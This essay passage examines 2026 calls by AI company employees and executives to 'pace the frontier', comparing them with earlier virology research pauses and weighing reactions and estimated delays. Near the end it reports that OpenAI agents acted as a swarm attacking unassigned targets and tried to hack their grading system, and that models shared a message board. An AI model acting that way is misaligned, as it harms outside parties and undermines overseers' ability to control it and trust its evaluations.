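Virology is a closer comparison, because researchers in the field twice asked for a pause and got very different reactions. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. After a public outcry, they and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012. They extended it to about a year, and no rival group of virologists organised against it.

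In the summer of 2014, after several accidents in American government laboratories, the Cambridge Working Group, which included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called for a halt to experiments that could create pandemic viruses until someone had credibly assessed their risks and benefits. It proposed a modern version of the Asilomar process, and more than 200 people eventually signed its statement. Within weeks of the call, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others responded by forming Scientists for Science, whose members argued that existing precautions were adequate and the research was essential. That group attracted more than 100 supporters.

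Both sides were scientists, but many of those who asked for the halt in 2014 didn't do the experiments they wanted to stop. The people who asked for the 2012 pause were pausing their own work. This suggests that a call from "within science" is better received mainly when the callers give up something themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2012 pause was partly a response to outside pressure and its organisers may have hoped to avoid something stricter.

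That October, the US government stopped funding some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause also affected coronavirus researchers who had expected their work to be outside the dispute, and officials soon exempted several projects. Researchers in related fields can therefore have good reason to worry about a halt aimed at other people's work.

Opponents of the slowdown who felt threatened by it were still willing to discuss safety with its supporters. Lipsitch and Fouchier both contributed to a debate published in *Nature Reviews Microbiology* in 2015, and people from both sides spoke at the same National Academies meetings. Some researchers may still have lost collaborators, and the dispute became much more bitter after Covid, when it merged with the argument over where the pandemic began.

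### What the AI company employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

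The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use it. They set no limit on development and didn't say how dangerous a system would have to be before a slowdown began. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they called for neither a stop nor a pause. The statement was therefore open both to supporters of Barten's postponement and to people who hoped the world would never need to slow down.

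In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered this vagueness a strength because it let people sign without agreeing on when to act. The signatories he quotes disagreed a good deal about slowing down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause, but called this the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable.

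Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. thezvi also reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of the percentage of employees who signed at three companies. The estimate is rough because Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn.

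| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4 per cent of these employees signed, although the share among senior researchers was probably much higher. As with the 2023 pause letter, nobody knows how many of the others agreed, and some may not have signed because they feared their managers.

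Some people who wanted a halt thought the statement too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to its opening, in which the signatories said that a good future was "not guaranteed". He compared them to engineers who praise the better commutes a bridge could bring when introducing a bridge that might collapse. A call mild enough for company executives to sign may leave the public with little idea of why the signatories are worried.

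### What Amodei added in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models. He said they should take enough time to make each system safe, and outsiders should check that they had done so. He specified that this did not mean halting training or technical progress.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could examine a model's training as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian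 ones.

Amodei also said a pause had made "little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive people in significant ways. He doubted that researchers could have learned much from them in the extra time. He thought current models were far more useful to study, and that an extra year or two before systems became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. The earlier argument that researchers need capable models therefore supports a slowdown now, if he is right that current models are worth studying. A supporter of the 2023 letter could reply that the time would have been useful for writing laws.

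ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed that progress should be slower than it could be and said that pacing was worth the downsides, although he too insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had also endorsed international rules for deciding when development should slow or stop.

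Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that each company should slow its own work when safety requires it (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking competitors to do the same. He thought companies already had good reasons to be careful, because customers would not want agents that ignored their instructions and companies would be liable for harm. His argument is stronger for defects that customers notice than for a system that behaves well until it can cause a catastrophe.

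Zuckerberg did support independent evaluators, and he urged other companies to follow Meta in using most of their computing power for products instead of racing towards systems that improve themselves. His dispute with Amodei was about coordination, and he showed no sign of withdrawing help from safety research. Zuckerberg's views had not stopped Meta's chief scientist from signing in July.

### Researchers outside the leading companies

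The July statement came from employees of frontier companies, so it doesn't measure academic opinion. The surveys described earlier, in which a majority of mostly academic respondents opposed a halt, are better evidence of what academics think. Academics might fear that measures to slow the largest companies would eventually restrict university research too.

Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes its pace hard to control, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". Open-source developers also had reason to ask who would decide what they could release. Willison, a software developer, discussed the statement alongside that summer's dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic had warned of their misuse and called for action against companies that copy a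 model's abilities by training on its output, but denied wanting to ban open models. When OpenAI endorsed the statement, it named the open-source community as a partner in developing the tools.

Yann LeCun remained the most prominent sceptic. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that poor oversight and badly designed test environments had caused the year's incidents with AI agents, and that companies could have prevented all of them. He called Amodei "deluded" and said that people working in AI safety usually have an agenda, then explained that he meant effective altruists.

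This is fairly direct evidence that a call from inside the industry doesn't prevent spillover. LeCun, who helped invent the technology, was criticising the head of one of its largest companies, yet his complaint extended to safety researchers in general. His reactions to the earlier public calls show that he had long held these opinions. He already had little goodwill toward safety researchers, so the 2026 appeals probably didn't reduce it much.

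### From a slower frontier to proposed laws

Politicians were less receptive than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China accused Amodei of following a Cold War playbook. But Trump's administration then backed a voluntary accord with AI companies, which Amodei said included steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators.

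On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how quickly AI could help build better AI. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits were great and he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed they could.

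Under his speed limit, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled the effect for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. He estimated that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own experiment with a 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. The company had also put off a large training run by six weeks, which Lifland estimated would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research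 would continue.

These are median estimates from wide ranges, but they show how far the insiders' proposals fall short of postponement. The earlier illustration supposed that a delay of about four and a half years would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, or roughly 0.9 points a year. At that rate, five months would reduce it by

0.9 × 5/12 ≈ 0.38 points.

If the waiting period had a 50 per cent chance of becoming law, its expected benefit would be about 0.19 points. That is more than twice the value of a call with a 2 per cent chance of winning the longer delay (0.08 points), but less than half the value of one with a 10 per cent chance (0.4). A modest request from insiders can therefore be worth more than an ambitious one from outsiders if it is much more likely to succeed. This calculation may understate the waiting period's benefit, because the months just before AI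 research becomes fully automatic could be unusually valuable.

| Proposal | What would happen first | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Barten, 2020 | AGI development stops | It resumes when the risk is below a threshold |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Governments help to develop ways of slowing AI | They use them if necessary |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies slow improvement and admit evaluators | Companies and countries coordinate limits |
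| Amodei, November 2026 | The law imposes a 60 to 90-day wait on using better models for AI research | An agency can lengthen the wait |
| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research and development pauses | Countries negotiate a long slowdown |

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, made two further complaints. He thought the embedded evaluators were not getting the full access that the companies had promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect trade secrets. He also wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part. Amodei's remark about authoritarian states is an objection to stopping alone, and it leaves readers unsure what he would want if nobody else could race ahead.

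### Kokotajlo's change of course

Kokotajlo wanted to keep AI risk out of the mainstream in 2020, but has since moved much further than Amodei. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in 2024, refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later gave up enforcing such agreements. In June 2024, he and other current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to let staff raise safety concerns without fear of punishment.

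He then founded the AI Futures Project. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025), is a detailed scenario with two endings, one in which companies race ahead and humanity loses control, and another in which they slow down and avoid that outcome. Scott Alexander, who in 2022 had made the fullest case against a hostile campaign, co-wrote it.

By 2026, Kokotajlo was openly promoting an international slowdown. He helped write *AI 2040: Plan A*, which compares possible plans for managing AI, and he became more optimistic about humanity's choices after the July statement, as thezvi reports. He also took the argument to a mass audience on Joe Rogan's podcast, an appearance that the hosts of ChinaTalk listed among that autumn's surprises. In December, Lifland wrote that the project's view was that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United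 States was serious about negotiating a longer slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

Lifland, not Kokotajlo, signed that post, so it may not match Kokotajlo's view in every detail. None of these statements is an admission that his 2020 prediction was wrong. He could still believe that a public call angers AI researchers but now think that the delay is worth more, or that too little time remains to protect the alliance. He had told Barten that research into people's responses might change his mind, but nothing in his later statements suggests that it did. His experience at OpenAI and the approach of AGI are more likely reasons for the change.

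### Why insiders spoke up in 2026

The shift in 2026 could be a success for earlier campaigners, for the people who avoided campaigning, or for neither.

Campaigners had spent more than three years making the idea of a pause familiar, and some employees may have found "pacing" easier to accept because it sounded moderate beside the campaigners' demands. Viemccoy's comment fits this explanation, and so does the choice of a new word, which thezvi thought helped separate the statement from earlier calls to pause or shut down AI. But the new word could equally be evidence that campaigners had turned people against the old ones.

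Amodei gave the campaigners little credit. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticised people who discussed AI risk in a quasi-religious way and called for extreme measures without enough evidence. His September essay linked to the 2023 pause letter only to explain why he had disagreed with it. A chief executive has reasons not to say that protesters were right, so his silence doesn't prove they had no influence, but there is little direct evidence that they had any.

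The list of signatories offers better support for the role of good relations. Many signatories were safety researchers at the companies, including Jan Leike and Chris Olah at Anthropic and Anca Dragan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's employees also signed at a much higher rate than its competitors' employees. At OpenAI's rate, about 186 of them would have signed instead of 546, and the total for the three companies would have been a third lower.

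People worried about AI may simply prefer to work at Anthropic, but the safety community's alliance with the industry was partly supposed to work this way. Staying on good terms with AI companies helped the community place people inside them who could later ask for a slowdown with more authority than outsiders. The weakness of this explanation is that these relationships already existed in 2023, when most company leaders declined to support a pause.

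The year's events explain the timing better. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He described the agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had assigned, sacrificed its own members for the group and tried to hack the system grading its performance. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

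The attack probably had less influence on the July statement. The public had known of OpenAI's part in it for only about a week, and collecting more than 1,100 signatures across rival companies must have taken some time. The statement concerns automated research and doesn't mention the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise attributed the momentum for a slowdown to that summer's unsettling leaps in capability. More alarm followed in August, when people learned that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, as thezvi recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. By the time Amodei published his essay, the incidents had had much longer to change people's minds.

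People reacted very differently to the same events, partly because of what they already believed. LeCun saw leaky test environments, Amodei saw a warning of catastrophe, and Zuckerberg saw a problem that each company could manage. People who already took loss of control seriously were more likely to treat the attack as evidence for it, and both the campaigners and the safety researchers inside the companies had spent years arguing that the risk was serious.

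Commercial interest may also have played a part. A slowdown that binds everyone hurts the leading companies less than one they adopt alone, and Amodei promised that developers could use the extra time without losing their commercial advantage. The US government had also begun to hold back model releases before the July statement. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of another. Companies facing sudden restrictions might prefer predictable rules they helped to write. But commercial interest can't explain the position of employees such as Carroll, who was willing to consider an indefinite ban on the work his employer sells.
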